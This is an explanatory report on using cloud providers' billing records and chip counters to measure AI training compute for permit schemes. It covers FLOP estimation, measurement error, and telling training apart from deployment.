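# Cloud providers as meters for AI compute permits

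## Compute permits and the case for measuring at the cloud

A compute permit is an authorisation to use a stated amount of computing power, or to hold a stated capacity, for a stated purpose and period. Lawmakers and researchers have proposed such permits for training large artificial intelligence models, because the most capable models require enormous amounts of computation on specialised chips. As of late 2026, no government appears to run a general permit system for training compute. There are laws with thresholds, a new American licence for capacity supplied to certain foreign customers, and many proposals, all of which depend on someone measuring compute. Cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing power, already measure it to bill their customers. Several researchers have therefore suggested the cloud as the metering point, the place in the compute supply where a regulator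 would take its readings.

A developer with a permit for 5 × 10^25 FLOP of training might not own enough chips and so rent a cluster from a cloud provider. If the regulator asks some weeks into training how much of the permit is left, the developer can give a figure from its own logs, and the cloud provider can give another from its bills and hardware readings. The figures may differ for honest or dishonest reasons, so someone has to decide which one counts.

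### Operations, speed and the ownership of machines

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single calculation, typically the multiplication or addition of two numbers. Work is counted in FLOP, and the rate of work in FLOP/s, or operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens the amount of compute a job uses to the distance a car travels. In that comparison, FLOP/s is the car's speed. The developer's permit covers a total number of operations, but a chip's specification sheet gives only its maximum rate.

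Suppose the rented cluster has 10,000 chips, each capable of at most 10^15 operations per second. At its peak rate of 10^19 FLOP/s, the cluster would use up the whole permit in 5 million seconds, or about 58 days. Real training jobs achieve only a share of the peak rate, called their utilisation. At 40 per cent utilisation, the permit lasts about 145 days. A regulator who knew only the size of the cluster and the length of the rental could easily misjudge the compute used by a factor of two.

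The chips are accelerators, processors built for the calculations AI needs, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) use "node" for a single computer, which may hold several accelerators, and "cluster" for a group of linked nodes that can work on one job. A data centre is the facility that houses them and supplies power and cooling. When the paper was written, frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, needed clusters of thousands to tens of thousands of accelerators.

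A developer can obtain a cluster in three ways. It can rent from a cloud provider, which owns the accelerators, assigns them to customers and charges for time on them. It can buy accelerators and rent space for them in someone else's data centre, which is called colocation. The landlord supplies electricity, cooling and a network connection, and may see little of the chips' activity beyond the power they draw. Or the developer can own both the accelerators and the building, so no outside firm hosts the machines. Only cloud rental routinely gives another company a detailed commercial record of accelerator use. Heim and colleagues extend the term "compute provider" to companies that supply themselves, so that a large technology firm could not escape the rules by labelling its use internal. The rules would then cover such a firm, but it would still be measuring its own use.

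### Three kinds of permit

Under a training-compute threshold, developers need a licence only for models above it. Two American proposals took this form. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, a model bill drafted by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. The bill would require developers of lower-compute models to register in advance and run benchmarks, and developers of higher-compute models to submit a safety plan and obtain a permit before training or deployment. A framework from Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King would have required notice of development, evaluation and a licence before deployment for models above a compute threshold. For this kind of licence, someone must measure the total number of operations that went into a model, across every run that contributed to it and every machine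 used. The total must be accurate for models near the threshold, but a rough figure is enough for those far above or below it.

A tradable allowance requires more accurate measurement. A regulator would cap the compute that all developers together may use in a period, issue allowances that add up to the cap, and let holders sell what they do not need, much as governments do with carbon emissions. Measurement has to cover every covered operation the holder performs in the period, across all its models and suppliers. Every operation has a price, so errors matter at any level of use, not only near a threshold. If the cloud's reading of the 5 × 10^25 FLOP permit is off by 20 per cent, the error is 10^25 FLOP, enough to train a model up to the threshold that the European Union uses for systemic risk.

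A licence for capacity covers machines up to a certain combined speed, whether or not they are busy. The US rule of November 2026 requires a licence of this kind where exported chips will give customers from China and certain other countries remote access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip capacity, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The regulator needs an inventory of the chips and a list of who can reach them, but doesn't need to count operations. Capacity sets only a loose upper bound on work. The 10,000-chip cluster above could perform at most about 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, more than six times what its user's permit allows.

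President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 used both quantities. It required reporting for models trained with more than 10^26 operations and for clusters above 10^20 operations per second with fast internal networks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) takes this pairing as a precedent for reporting by clouds. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025, but it still shows what officials once thought workable.

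### The thresholds in law

The main thresholds that legislatures have enacted trigger duties for developers. None of them is a permit.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so classes it as a model with systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The text consolidated to 27 July 2026 still gives that figure, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The developer of such a model must assess and mitigate systemic risks, test the model, secure it and report serious incidents. A lower figure of 10^23 FLOP helps to decide whether a model is general-purpose, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

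California and New York set their thresholds at ten times the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, uses the same wording. The law firm Wiley reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026 and that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. A model that used the entire imagined permit would be at five times the EU threshold and half the threshold in California and New York.

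These comparisons don't account for differences in what people count as "training compute". No agreed standard existed when *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* appeared, and published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a broad body of data. California and New York also count fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The European definition is broader still and includes synthetic data generation, where an existing model produces text or images for the new one to learn from. A developer and a cloud provider could each count correctly and still get different totals for the same model, so a permit would have to state which activities it covers.

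The thresholds may also change. The Commission can amend the European one, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged it to do so. The article added that tens of models were about to cross the threshold and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, according to the National Law Review.

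All of these duties fall on the company that makes the model. In the AI Act, the "provider" of a general-purpose model is the firm that develops it and puts it on the market, and a cloud company does not become one by renting out servers. California's duties apply to a person who has trained a frontier model or begun to. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that in New York, companies that merely host models developed by others are not frontier developers. None of these threshold provisions requires a cloud company to count its customers' operations. California also does not require a developer's transparency report to include a compute figure. In practice, the developer works out for itself whether it has crossed 10^26 operations. Ansari found that the EU, the UK's voluntary arrangements and the revoked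 American order also relied on developers' own word, and that none had an independent technical means of checking it.

### Why the cloud

Compute could also be metered on the developer's own computer system or on the chip itself. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log every workload in a database by GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one accelerator in use for one hour. They concede that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown in AI development against companies with strong reasons to cheat, but argue that further auditing could hold the error to about 6 per cent. Chips could count their own operations in tamper-resistant circuitry, but Ansari says this still needs research. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, and four more years before enough of the world's chips have the circuitry. By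 contrast, he classes clouds' billing records and technical data as deployable today.

Heim and colleagues built their case in 2024 on that existing stock of records. They gave compute providers four roles:

- Securers protect models, training data and trade secrets from theft, with guards and locks as well as firewalls.
- Record keepers retain information about who their customers are and how much computing they use, much of which they already hold for billing.
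- Verifiers actively check a customer's identity, the kind of job it is running and whether its compute use matches what it has reported.
- Enforcers slow, limit or cut off a customer that breaks the rules.

Under this scheme, a cloud might keep most records to itself and give them to the government only under a legal duty, such as a warrant or a mandatory notice of a very large training run. In one of the paper's examples, which comes close to a permit, a developer tells the cloud that it used its compute to train several small models, which need no special approval, and the cloud checks whether the pattern of use fits that account. In another, the cloud withholds machines for a run above the threshold until the developer proves that it has notified the government. A permit system would need both checks, plus a check of the developer's remaining permit balance before the run starts.

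Heim and colleagues judged that keeping records and cutting off accounts were "highly feasible" with the tools cloud providers had in 2024. They thought providers could count the operations used in large-scale training and deployment, and could probably tell the two apart, but could not check which code or data a customer had used without looking inside the customer's files. These are engineering judgements about cooperative customers. Ansari later concluded that the accuracy and completeness of cloud reporting remain untested when the customer is trying to deceive.

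The paper models the role of cloud providers on that of banks. Governments make banks identify their customers, keep records and stop suspicious payments, which spares the state from watching every account holder, and they put similar duties on airlines. Cloud providers looked even easier to regulate this way, because building clusters is so expensive that only a few firms can do it at scale, far fewer than there are banks, and each typically serves several AI developers. A provider can also sort its customers by how much computing they use, so a regulator needs to look only at the handful capable of training a frontier model. And a provider can withdraw rented computing from one customer at any time, whereas an exporter has little control over a chip once it has shipped.

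The small number of large cloud providers is a weaker reason to measure compute there than it first appears. Frontier developers are also few, as Heim and colleagues acknowledge, and a regulator could write to all of them about as easily. A better reason is that the cloud provider keeps its own records of machine time for billing, separate from the developer's, and a customer who pays by the hour will object to an inflated count. The provider may also notice a large training run by a developer who has told the regulator nothing. Both advantages weaken when the provider and the developer are the same company or close partners, and Heim and colleagues observed in 2024 that the most advanced AI research was taking place at or with the largest cloud companies.

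### From rental to permit balance

For the developer with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a working system would have to complete six steps. Each step uses the result of the previous one, so an early error carries through to the balance.

1. Identify the customer. The cloud establishes which company is renting the cluster, who owns it, and which permit it holds. A reseller or a subsidiary may stand in between.
2. Count the operations. Bills give accelerator-hours, and someone has to turn those into FLOP with an estimate of utilisation or with readings from the hardware.
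3. Classify the work. If the permit covers training only, the cloud must leave out the computing that serves the model's users, which over the life of a popular model can exceed the training compute many times over.
4. Sign the record, so that the regulator can tell where it came from and whether anyone has altered it since.
5. Check for omissions. The developer may have rented from a second cloud or used machines of its own, and a perfectly accurate reading from the first cloud would include none of that work.
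6. Charge the permit. The regulator subtracts the accepted figure from the 5 × 10^25 FLOP and, if nothing is left, decides whether the cloud must stop the run.

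## Counting operations from bills and hardware readings

A cloud provider's invoice lists machines and hours, while a permit for training compute counts operations. To convert one into the other, someone multiplies four quantities:

FLOP = number of accelerators × peak FLOP/s per accelerator × utilisation × active seconds

The provider knows how many accelerators it assigned and for how long, and the manufacturer publishes each chip's peak rate. Utilisation is harder to determine, because it depends on how well the customer's software keeps the chips supplied with work. The chips can also be active for less time than the customer is billed for.

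Heim and colleagues call this compute accounting and describe two versions. A theoretical estimate starts from the bill and uses the machines assigned, their peak rate, the hours and an assumed utilisation. An empirical estimate replaces that assumption with readings from the machines, such as counters on the chips, power draw and network traffic. Even a perfect reading gives only an upper limit on the compute that went into a particular model, because the customer may have used some of the measured compute for other work.

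### The estimate from the bill

Suppose the developer with the permit for 5 × 10^25 FLOP rents 16,384 Nvidia H100s for 60 days, or 5,184,000 seconds. An H100 can perform at most 989 × 10^12 operations per second (989 teraFLOP/s) in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, derive that figure from the chip's design, which has 132 processing blocks, each performing 4,096 operations per clock cycle at 1,830 million cycles per second. At full speed for the whole rental, the cluster would perform:

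16,384 × 989 × 10^12 × 5,184,000 ≈ 8.4 × 10^25 FLOP

At 40 per cent utilisation it would perform 3.4 × 10^25 operations. The invoice shows about 23.6 million accelerator-hours in both cases, but the developer would exceed its permit in one and have a third of it left in the other.

The full-speed figure is an upper limit, so a rental whose figure is below a threshold cannot have crossed that threshold on its own. Multiplying the figure by an assumed utilisation of 40 per cent gives an estimate that may be too low, so it is no longer an upper limit.

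The ceiling also depends on the number format. Chips handle shorter numbers faster, and an H100's peak in 8-bit arithmetic is 1,978 teraFLOP/s, twice the 16-bit rate. The same 16,384 chips over the same 60 days then have a ceiling of 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP. The 16-bit ceiling is below the 10^26 threshold in California and New York, and the 8-bit ceiling is above it, although the cluster would need to run at about 60 per cent utilisation to reach the threshold. The gap is wider on newer chips such as Nvidia's GB200, which also supports 4-bit arithmetic at four times its 16-bit peak. A safe ceiling therefore has to use the fastest format the chip supports, which makes it a looser bound on any developer who trains in 16-bit. The American export-control measure, total processing performance, avoids the problem by multiplying the rate by the bit length, so an H100 scores the same in both formats, but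 the training thresholds in the previous section count operations without adjusting for bit length.

Published estimates can disagree even about a single chip. Heim and colleagues calculated that a run of 10^26 operations would take around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 per cent utilisation. Those numbers imply a peak of about 630 teraFLOP/s per chip. With the 16-bit peak of 989, the sum is:

10^26 ÷ (989 × 10^12 × 0.34 × 7,776,000 seconds) ≈ 38,000 accelerators

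Their footnote gives no peak rate, so the source of the difference is unclear. The difference would matter because a regulator who looked only for rentals of 60,000 chips would overlook a customer who could finish the same run in the same time with 40,000. A permit rule would have to specify a peak rate for every chip model and number format.

### What the counters measure

Data-centre chips contain counters that engineers use to find slow or faulty machines, and cloud providers can read them with the manufacturer's monitoring software. The percentage that dashboards label "GPU utilization" is of little use for counting operations. *DCGM Metrics*, the manual of the cluster-management tool Omnia, defines it as the share of time in which at least one program was running on the chip, so the reading can be 100 per cent while most of the chip's circuits are waiting for data.

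Nvidia's *Profiling*, the documentation for its Data Center GPU Manager, lists more specific readings. One is the share of time that the chip's processing blocks had work assigned, even if that work was waiting for memory. The most relevant is tensor activity, the share of clock cycles in which the tensor cores were active. Tensor cores are circuits built for multiplying matrices, the grids of numbers that make up most of a neural network's arithmetic. Pedersen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that matrix multiplication accounts for 99.8 per cent of the operations in a typical layer of a transformer, the design behind most language models, so a meter that counted only matrix multiplication would miss very few operations.

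All of these readings are averages over an interval, by default one second and at least a tenth of a second, rather than counts. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a second Nvidia interface that adds up activity continuously and so misses no short bursts, but the interface does not release the raw totals either. Ansari cites a RAND analysis according to which the H100's counters already track floating-point operations. Engineers can get such counts with Nvidia's developer tools, as Pedersen and colleagues did for single matrix multiplications, but those tools slow the program and need to be set up for each job. For continuous monitoring, a provider has to reconstruct the count from activity.

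Pedersen and colleagues, who work at Nvidia, propose a way to do this with two readings:

utilisation ≈ tensor activity × (actual clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)

A chip slows its clock when it gets hot or draws too much power. Each cycle still does the same amount of work, but the chip completes fewer cycles per second, so a meter has to account for clock speed as well as tensor activity. If tensor activity is 50 per cent and the clock averages 1,464 MHz against the H100's maximum of 1,830 MHz, utilisation is 40 per cent. In one test of sustained 16-bit multiplication, the clock averaged 1,352 MHz, and a meter that assumed full clock speed would have overstated the operations by 35 per cent. The H100's general clock can reach 1,980 MHz, but its tensor cores stop at 1,830 MHz in the formats used for training, so dividing by the general figure would understate the work by about 8 per cent.

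The team first tested the formula on matrix multiplications of known size, running 500 of them for five minutes each on every combination of chip and number format. The average error ranged from 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points of utilisation. Part of the error arose because the chip processes matrices in fixed-size tiles and pads incomplete tiles with zeros, so it performs more operations than the mathematics requires. After the team corrected for padding, at least 95 per cent of the estimates fell within two points of the true figure. For a job at 40 per cent utilisation, two points amount to 5 per cent of the operations.

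The second test used 608 real training jobs, which an internal research group ran on between 8 and 5,888 H100s in August and September 2025. The team had no known answer to check against, so it compared the counters with the utilisation that the training software reported. The correlation was 0.53, where 1 would mean that the two figures rose and fell exactly together. The abstract gives 0.78, which excludes 82 jobs in which the software had miscounted. Excluding them is a fair way to assess the counters, but a regulator comparing the two figures would have no list of miscounted jobs to remove. On average the figures differed by 6.2 percentage points, about a quarter of the mean utilisation of 25 per cent. They were closer for large jobs. In the groups that used 768 chips or more, the average difference was 2 to 12 per cent of the software's figure, which is encouraging for a permit system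 because frontier training runs are larger still. But the test used Nvidia's own chips, and the researchers had no reason to distort the readings.

### Visibility by type of service

Whether a provider can take these readings depends on who controls the machine's software. Nvidia requires administrator rights to read the counters, and who holds those rights varies with the type of cloud service.

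In a managed training service, the customer supplies code and data, and the provider's software starts the job on machines the provider administers. The provider knows when each job began and ended and how many accelerators it used. It can also collect tensor activity and clock speed throughout the job, so it can estimate the number of operations empirically without the customer's help.

A customer who rents a virtual machine gets an operating system that runs on the provider's hypervisor, the software that divides a physical computer among customers. Heim and colleagues suggest taking measurements in the hypervisor. For demanding AI work, however, providers commonly assign a whole accelerator to the virtual machine, and the driver that communicates with the chip then runs inside the customer's system. The provider still knows when the machine was on, but to read the chip's counters it may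 need the customer to install a monitoring program or grant access.

In a bare-metal rental, the customer controls all the software on the physical machine. The provider can ask for a monitoring program in the contract, but the customer can stop it. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* describes a fleet-monitoring service that also depends on an agent running on the enrolled machine. Readings can also be missing for legitimate reasons. Nvidia's developer tools need the same counters as the monitoring software, so an engineer has to pause monitoring to study a slow program, which leaves the readings blank. A regulator could not tell from a blank alone whether someone was fixing a fault or hiding a run.

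Without access to the machine's software, the provider can still measure power and network traffic from outside. A node draws much more power when working than when idle, but Heim and colleagues note that power does not rise in simple proportion to operations, and that moving data uses energy too. Someone would have to calibrate the relationship for each kind of device. Traffic between nodes shows which machines were probably working on the same job, and traffic into and out of the cluster can reveal that machines elsewhere took part. The provider could use these readings to confirm that a cluster was busy for 55 of its 60 days, but not to determine whether it ran at 30 or 40 per cent utilisation.

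Billing data exists for all three services, and Heim and colleagues judged it very difficult or impossible for a customer to alter. From six interviews with cloud providers between October 2023 and February 2024, they found that many also collect cluster and node readings to keep their services running well. No major provider had published its exact procedures for measuring and billing use. Billing intervals run from seconds to hours for machines rented on demand, and from days to months for reserved ones. The customers of most interest to a regulator tend to be billed at the longer intervals. According to McDougall, Scott and Sankaralingam (2025), in *Agora*, frontier laboratories and others with sustained training needs buy capacity at a negotiated price instead of paying for metered use. Their invoices show what they reserved but may give little information about when they used it.

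### The error budget

The estimate of 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP for the imagined rental assumes 16-bit arithmetic and 40 per cent utilisation. The table starts from this estimate and changes one assumption at a time. The 10 per cent of idle time and 5 per cent of repeated work are illustrative. The other values come from chip specifications or from measurements by Pedersen and colleagues.

| Change in the assumption | Revised count (FLOP) | Record that would show it |
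|---|---|---|
| Utilisation was 20 per cent | 1.7 × 10^25 | Tensor activity and clock speed |
| Utilisation was 50 per cent | 4.2 × 10^25 | Tensor activity and clock speed |
| The developer used 8-bit arithmetic throughout | 6.7 × 10^25 | The developer's training settings |
| The machines were idle for 10 per cent of the rental | 3.0 × 10^25 | Job times, power or counters |
| The count leaves out steps repeated after crashes, an extra 5 per cent | 3.2 × 10^25 | The developer's training logs |
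| The count leaves out recomputed results | 2.5 × 10^25 | The developer's training settings |
| The count leaves out padding of 2 to 5 per cent | 3.2 to 3.3 × 10^25 | Sizes of the matrices |

Utilisation varies more than the customary figure of 40 per cent suggests. Pedersen and colleagues found that training utilisation averaged about 20 per cent over two weeks in a group of large internal clusters, below the 35 to 50 per cent they describe as healthy. Small mistakes can cause large drops. In one robotics project on 256 H100s, utilisation rose two and a half times after the team switched off a debugging option that had been left on by mistake. The hourly charge on the bill would have been the same before and after the fix.

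The type of job affects utilisation even more. McDougall and colleagues measured 321 configurations in which language models answered requests on a machine with eight Nvidia B200s, and found a median tensor activity of only 2.1 per cent. They used small batches of requests, so a busy commercial service might have higher activity. But a provider that assumed 40 per cent utilisation for such a machine could overstate the machine's operations almost twentyfold. A provider therefore needs to know whether a cluster is training or serving a model before choosing a utilisation figure.

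Counters solve the utilisation problem but don't identify the number format, because the tensor activity reading is the same whether the chip is multiplying 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Pedersen and colleagues saw the effect in a training run on 6,144 accelerators. The run normally mixed 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic, but the team switched to 16-bit only during some debugging periods. The number of operations per second stayed roughly constant, but measured utilisation rose because the chips' peak rate was lower with 16-bit arithmetic alone. A meter that kept using the old peak would have wrongly recorded an increase in operations.

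To handle mixed formats, the team calculated an effective peak, weighted by the share of operations in each format:

effective peak = total operations ÷ sum of (operations in each format ÷ peak in that format)

If an H100 does half of its operations in 16-bit and half in 8-bit, its effective peak is about 1,319 teraFLOP/s. This is below the midpoint of the two peaks because the 16-bit half takes twice as long as the 8-bit half. The method is sound, but the split between 16-bit and 8-bit operations comes from the developer, so the cloud's reading is not fully independent of what the developer reports.

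Sparsity can introduce another factor of two. Nvidia advertises a rate for sparse arithmetic, in which software sets half of certain values to zero and the chip skips those multiplications. The sparse 16-bit rate is double the dense rate. A regulator who copied it from a specification sheet would calculate a ceiling of 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP for the rental, twice the correct ceiling for a training run that used dense arithmetic.

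Long training runs routinely crash and restart. Developers save a copy of the model at intervals, and after a crash they resume from the last copy and repeat the steps since then. Pedersen and colleagues' data from the 6,144-chip run covers 711 hours and 174 separate jobs. Counters register repeated steps twice, because the chips performed them twice. Whether the permit should do the same is a policy choice. A rule meant to limit total compute would count the repeated work, but one meant to identify powerful models might not, since the lost steps added nothing to the final model.

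Training uses the intermediate results of each calculation twice, first on the way forward through the model and again when adjusting its parameters. To save memory, a developer can discard these results and recompute them. Full recomputation increases the work in a training step from three units to about four. Pedersen and colleagues found a run on 256 GB200s in which the training software reported 26 per cent utilisation and the hardware counters showed 34 per cent. When the software included the recomputed work, its figure rose to 33 per cent.

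Chips from other makers need their own methods. Omnia's manual uses a separate tool to read AMD accelerators, and Nvidia warns against assuming that a reading available on one generation of its chips exists on another. Accelerator-hours are not a common unit either. *The anachronism of whole-GPU accounting* (2022) tested software from the IceCube neutrino observatory on 14 GPU models and found that performance varied so much that a "GPU-hour" was a poor measure of work. It recommended counting hours of the smaller cores inside each chip, which tracked actual output better. Others have tried energy as the common unit, and *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) lists one such scheme, for the Setonix supercomputer, among the few academic precedents. None of these units measures operations, so a permit in FLOP would still need a conversion for each chip.

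The two largest uncertainties, utilisation and number format, multiply. If utilisation can be anywhere from 20 to 50 per cent and the arithmetic can be 16-bit or 8-bit, the same bill is consistent with 1.7 × 10^25 to 8.4 × 10^25 FLOP, a fivefold range. If the provider has counter readings and reliable information about the number format, the results for large jobs suggest that its count would differ from the developer's by around 10 per cent. A bill alone is therefore good enough to decide whom to investigate, but too imprecise to set the deduction from a permit balance.

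### How developers count under the EU's guidance

The EU's systemic-risk threshold is based on total training compute, so an annex to the European Commission's guidelines (2025) gives developers two ways to estimate it. The hardware-based approach tracks GPU use and so resembles the cloud's calculation. In the architecture-based approach, the developer calculates the number of training operations from the model's design. Either method must be accurate to within 30 per cent, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

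The architecture-based method can be quite simple. For many language models, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a word or piece of a word in the training data. Two of the six occur on the way forward through the model and four during the adjustment of its parameters. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 14 trillion tokens would therefore need:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.4 × 10^13) ≈ 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP

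That matches the cloud's estimate for the imagined rental. But if the developer used full recomputation, the chips would have performed about 4.5 × 10^25 operations. Without either making a calculation error, the developer could tell the regulator that 1.6 × 10^25 operations remained on its permit while the cloud put the balance at 0.5 × 10^25.

More exact formulas are also easier to get wrong. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI computing systems, includes a tool that estimates operations per token from the number of active parameters, the number of layers, the length of the text and other details. In mixture-of-experts models, the active count is lower than the total because each token uses only some of the parameters. If the active count is unavailable, the tool uses the total, which would inflate the result for these models. The tool also reports utilisation as a percentage of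 the chip's 16-bit peak, so a regulator who multiplied it by the 8-bit peak would double the count.

Pedersen and colleagues found two such errors in Megatron-LM, Nvidia's training software. In one, the software reported 54 per cent utilisation for a job on 288 chips, while the counters showed 26 per cent. The model compressed its data before passing it to the expert parts, but the software's formula ignored the compression and overstated the operations about threefold. After a correction, the software reported 18 per cent, well below the counters. In the other, the software treated several kinds of layer as identical and reported 25 per cent utilisation when the counters showed 16 per cent. Later runs with a corrected formula agreed with the counters to within about 4 per cent. A cloud provider's reading would have caught both errors, so a second count is worth having even when the developer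 is honest.

The developer and the cloud may also count different activities. The EU total covers computing that contributes directly to changes in the model's parameters, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. A failed experiment that left nothing in the final model would therefore seem to fall outside the total, though it appears on the cloud's bill. The developer must also count the computing it used to generate synthetic data somewhere else, which does not appear on that bill.

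A 30 per cent margin on the permit for 5 × 10^25 FLOP is 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. With tradable allowances, every holder would have an incentive to choose the permitted method that gave the lower count.

### Records that others could check

A regulator or customer who doubts the cloud provider's figure needs a more detailed record than the total on an invoice. McDougall and colleagues designed a system, Agora, that keeps such a record. It is designed to charge customers for the resources they use, not the time they rent, but a regulator could also use its meter. Software on each machine reads three counters about ten times a second: tensor activity, memory activity and traffic between chips. The machine calculates the charge, compresses and encrypts the readings, and sends them to a central database. The customer can later compare the itemised record with its own observations.

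Each counter reading is an average over its interval, so adding up activity multiplied by time gives the same total at any sampling rate, apart from errors in the counters themselves. More frequent readings would only help to show which part of a run caused a charge. Clock speed is different because Nvidia's software reports its value at a single moment, but Pedersen and colleagues found that this adds little error. Over 50 minutes, an estimate based on readings every 30 seconds stayed within about 0.2 percentage points of one based on readings every second.

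The data takes little storage. McDougall and colleagues calculate that 500 machines with eight GPUs each would produce roughly 10 terabytes a year. At that rate, the 16,384-chip rental would generate about 7 terabytes in 60 days. Sampling every 50 microseconds would need new software and raise the volume 2,000-fold, to more than 20 petabytes a year for the 500 machines. Counting operations doesn't require such detail. To produce a figure in FLOP, Agora would also have to record clock speed and number format.

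A provider could also make up the record, as McDougall and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest committing to the log step by step, so that later changes would show, but leave this to future work. Even then, both sides would have to trust the counters. Ansari considers existing counters the weakest basis for metering against a determined cheat, because their designers meant them for debugging and software can reach them through the chip's firmware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses chips that would report the quantity of compute in a form outsiders could verify, and lists resistance to physical tampering among the unsolved problems.

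Outside auditors could check the simpler part of the calculation sooner. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) propose audits of the computing capacity that cloud providers supply to customers, which they think governments could introduce in about a year. They call the method novel and relatively invasive, and rate its effectiveness as medium. Such an audit could confirm that the developer had 16,384 H100s for 60 days, and therefore the ceiling of 8.4 × 10^25 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. To work out how much of that capacity the developer used, the auditors would also need the counter readings and the number format.

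## Telling training from deployment

To meter a permit that covers only training, the cloud has to know what the accelerators were doing as well as how many operations they performed. Suppose the developer with the permit for 5 × 10^25 FLOP spent 40 days of its 60-day rental training a new model and the other 20 answering users' requests with an old one. If the cluster worked at the same rate throughout, only 2.3 × 10^25 of the 3.4 × 10^25 operations count against the permit. A cloud that could not separate the two jobs would count 50% too many. If the permit covered only deployment, the cloud would count three times the correct number.

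Working out a job's type without reading the customer's code or data is usually called workload classification. Heim and colleagues divide a model's life into four stages: design, when researchers try out ideas; training, when the model learns from a large dataset; enhancement, when developers refine it with less data; and deployment. A training permit would have to state which of the first three stages it covers, and the cloud provider would have to recognise them.

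### Signals a cloud can observe

In each training step, the model processes a batch of examples (the forward pass), then the software calculates how each parameter contributed to the errors (the backward pass) and adjusts the parameters (the optimiser update). Deployment needs only the forward pass, and users are usually waiting for the result. These two differences produce most of the signals that distinguish training from deployment.

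The number of accelerators is the easiest signal to read because it appears on the bill. A frontier training run needs a very large cluster, and O'Gara and colleagues describe fast links between the accelerators as a key requirement, so a cluster with slow links is less likely to be used for one. But popular services also need many chips, and a developer can use the same cluster for training and deployment at different times, so the size of a rental shows little beyond what the customer could do with it.

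A training run keeps chip utilisation fairly constant, because the next batch of data is always ready. The load on a model served to the public rises and falls over the day as its users come and go. Some deployment also has a steady load, such as when a customer has a model summarise millions of documents overnight.

Communication between chips is more informative. All the machines in a training run adjust the same model, so they exchange results at every step, in patterns that depend on how the developer has divided the model and the data. In deployment, each copy of the model handles its own requests, so copies exchange little data with each other, although a large model may be spread over several chips that exchange a lot. A training cluster usually has little contact with the internet during a run, while a deployed service constantly receives requests and sends replies.

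Power draw also differs between training and deployment. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) reason that training on a given amount of text uses about three times as much energy as running the model on it, because a backward pass takes about twice as many operations as a forward pass. A cloud provider cannot apply that ratio directly, because it doesn't know how much text the chips have processed, but the extra work does show up in the power readings. A whole building's electricity meter is much less useful. Ansari notes that power alone cannot separate AI training from other heavy computing such as climate simulation or financial modelling, and in April 2026 he knew of no published study of how often power-based detection raises false alarms.

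### Declaration, classification and follow-up

None of these signals is conclusive alone, so Heim and colleagues suggest combining them with what the customer says about the job. The cloud provider first lists the hardware configurations it offers that could train a frontier model efficiently, of which there may be only a few. It then collects readings from jobs of known type on those configurations and uses them to set simple thresholds or to train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new ones. Providers with similar hardware could pool their examples.

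After this preparation, the cloud provider can follow the same steps for each customer who rents a relevant configuration. It checks the customer's identity and asks what the cluster is for. While the job runs, it compares the readings with the customer's declared purpose, and its staff investigate when the classifier is unsure.

In the example above, the developer would declare 40 days of training followed by 20 days of deployment. The cloud provider would expect steady load and regular bursts of traffic between machines in the first period, then load that varies with demand and more external traffic. If the first pattern continued into day 45, the training might have overrun, or the developer might have started a second run. The provider would have to ask the developer which had happened, and could request job records to support the answer. The declaration makes classification easier because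 the classifier tests one specific claim instead of choosing among every possible kind of job.

### The early 95 per cent result

The 95 per cent accuracy that writers on compute governance often cite for workload classification does not measure the ability to tell training from deployment. It comes from work on the MIT Supercloud, a research computing cluster.

In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) set the task of identifying which neural network a job used from about 60 seconds of readings. The readings covered seven quantities, including utilisation, memory, temperature and power. One of the team's baseline methods reached 93 per cent accuracy. The team ran and labelled 3,430 jobs on the MIT Supercloud cluster, covering ten types of network in 26 variants, but most jobs used the four types that process images. The part of the cluster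 with accelerators had 224 machines, each with two Nvidia V100s, a chip several generations old by 2026.

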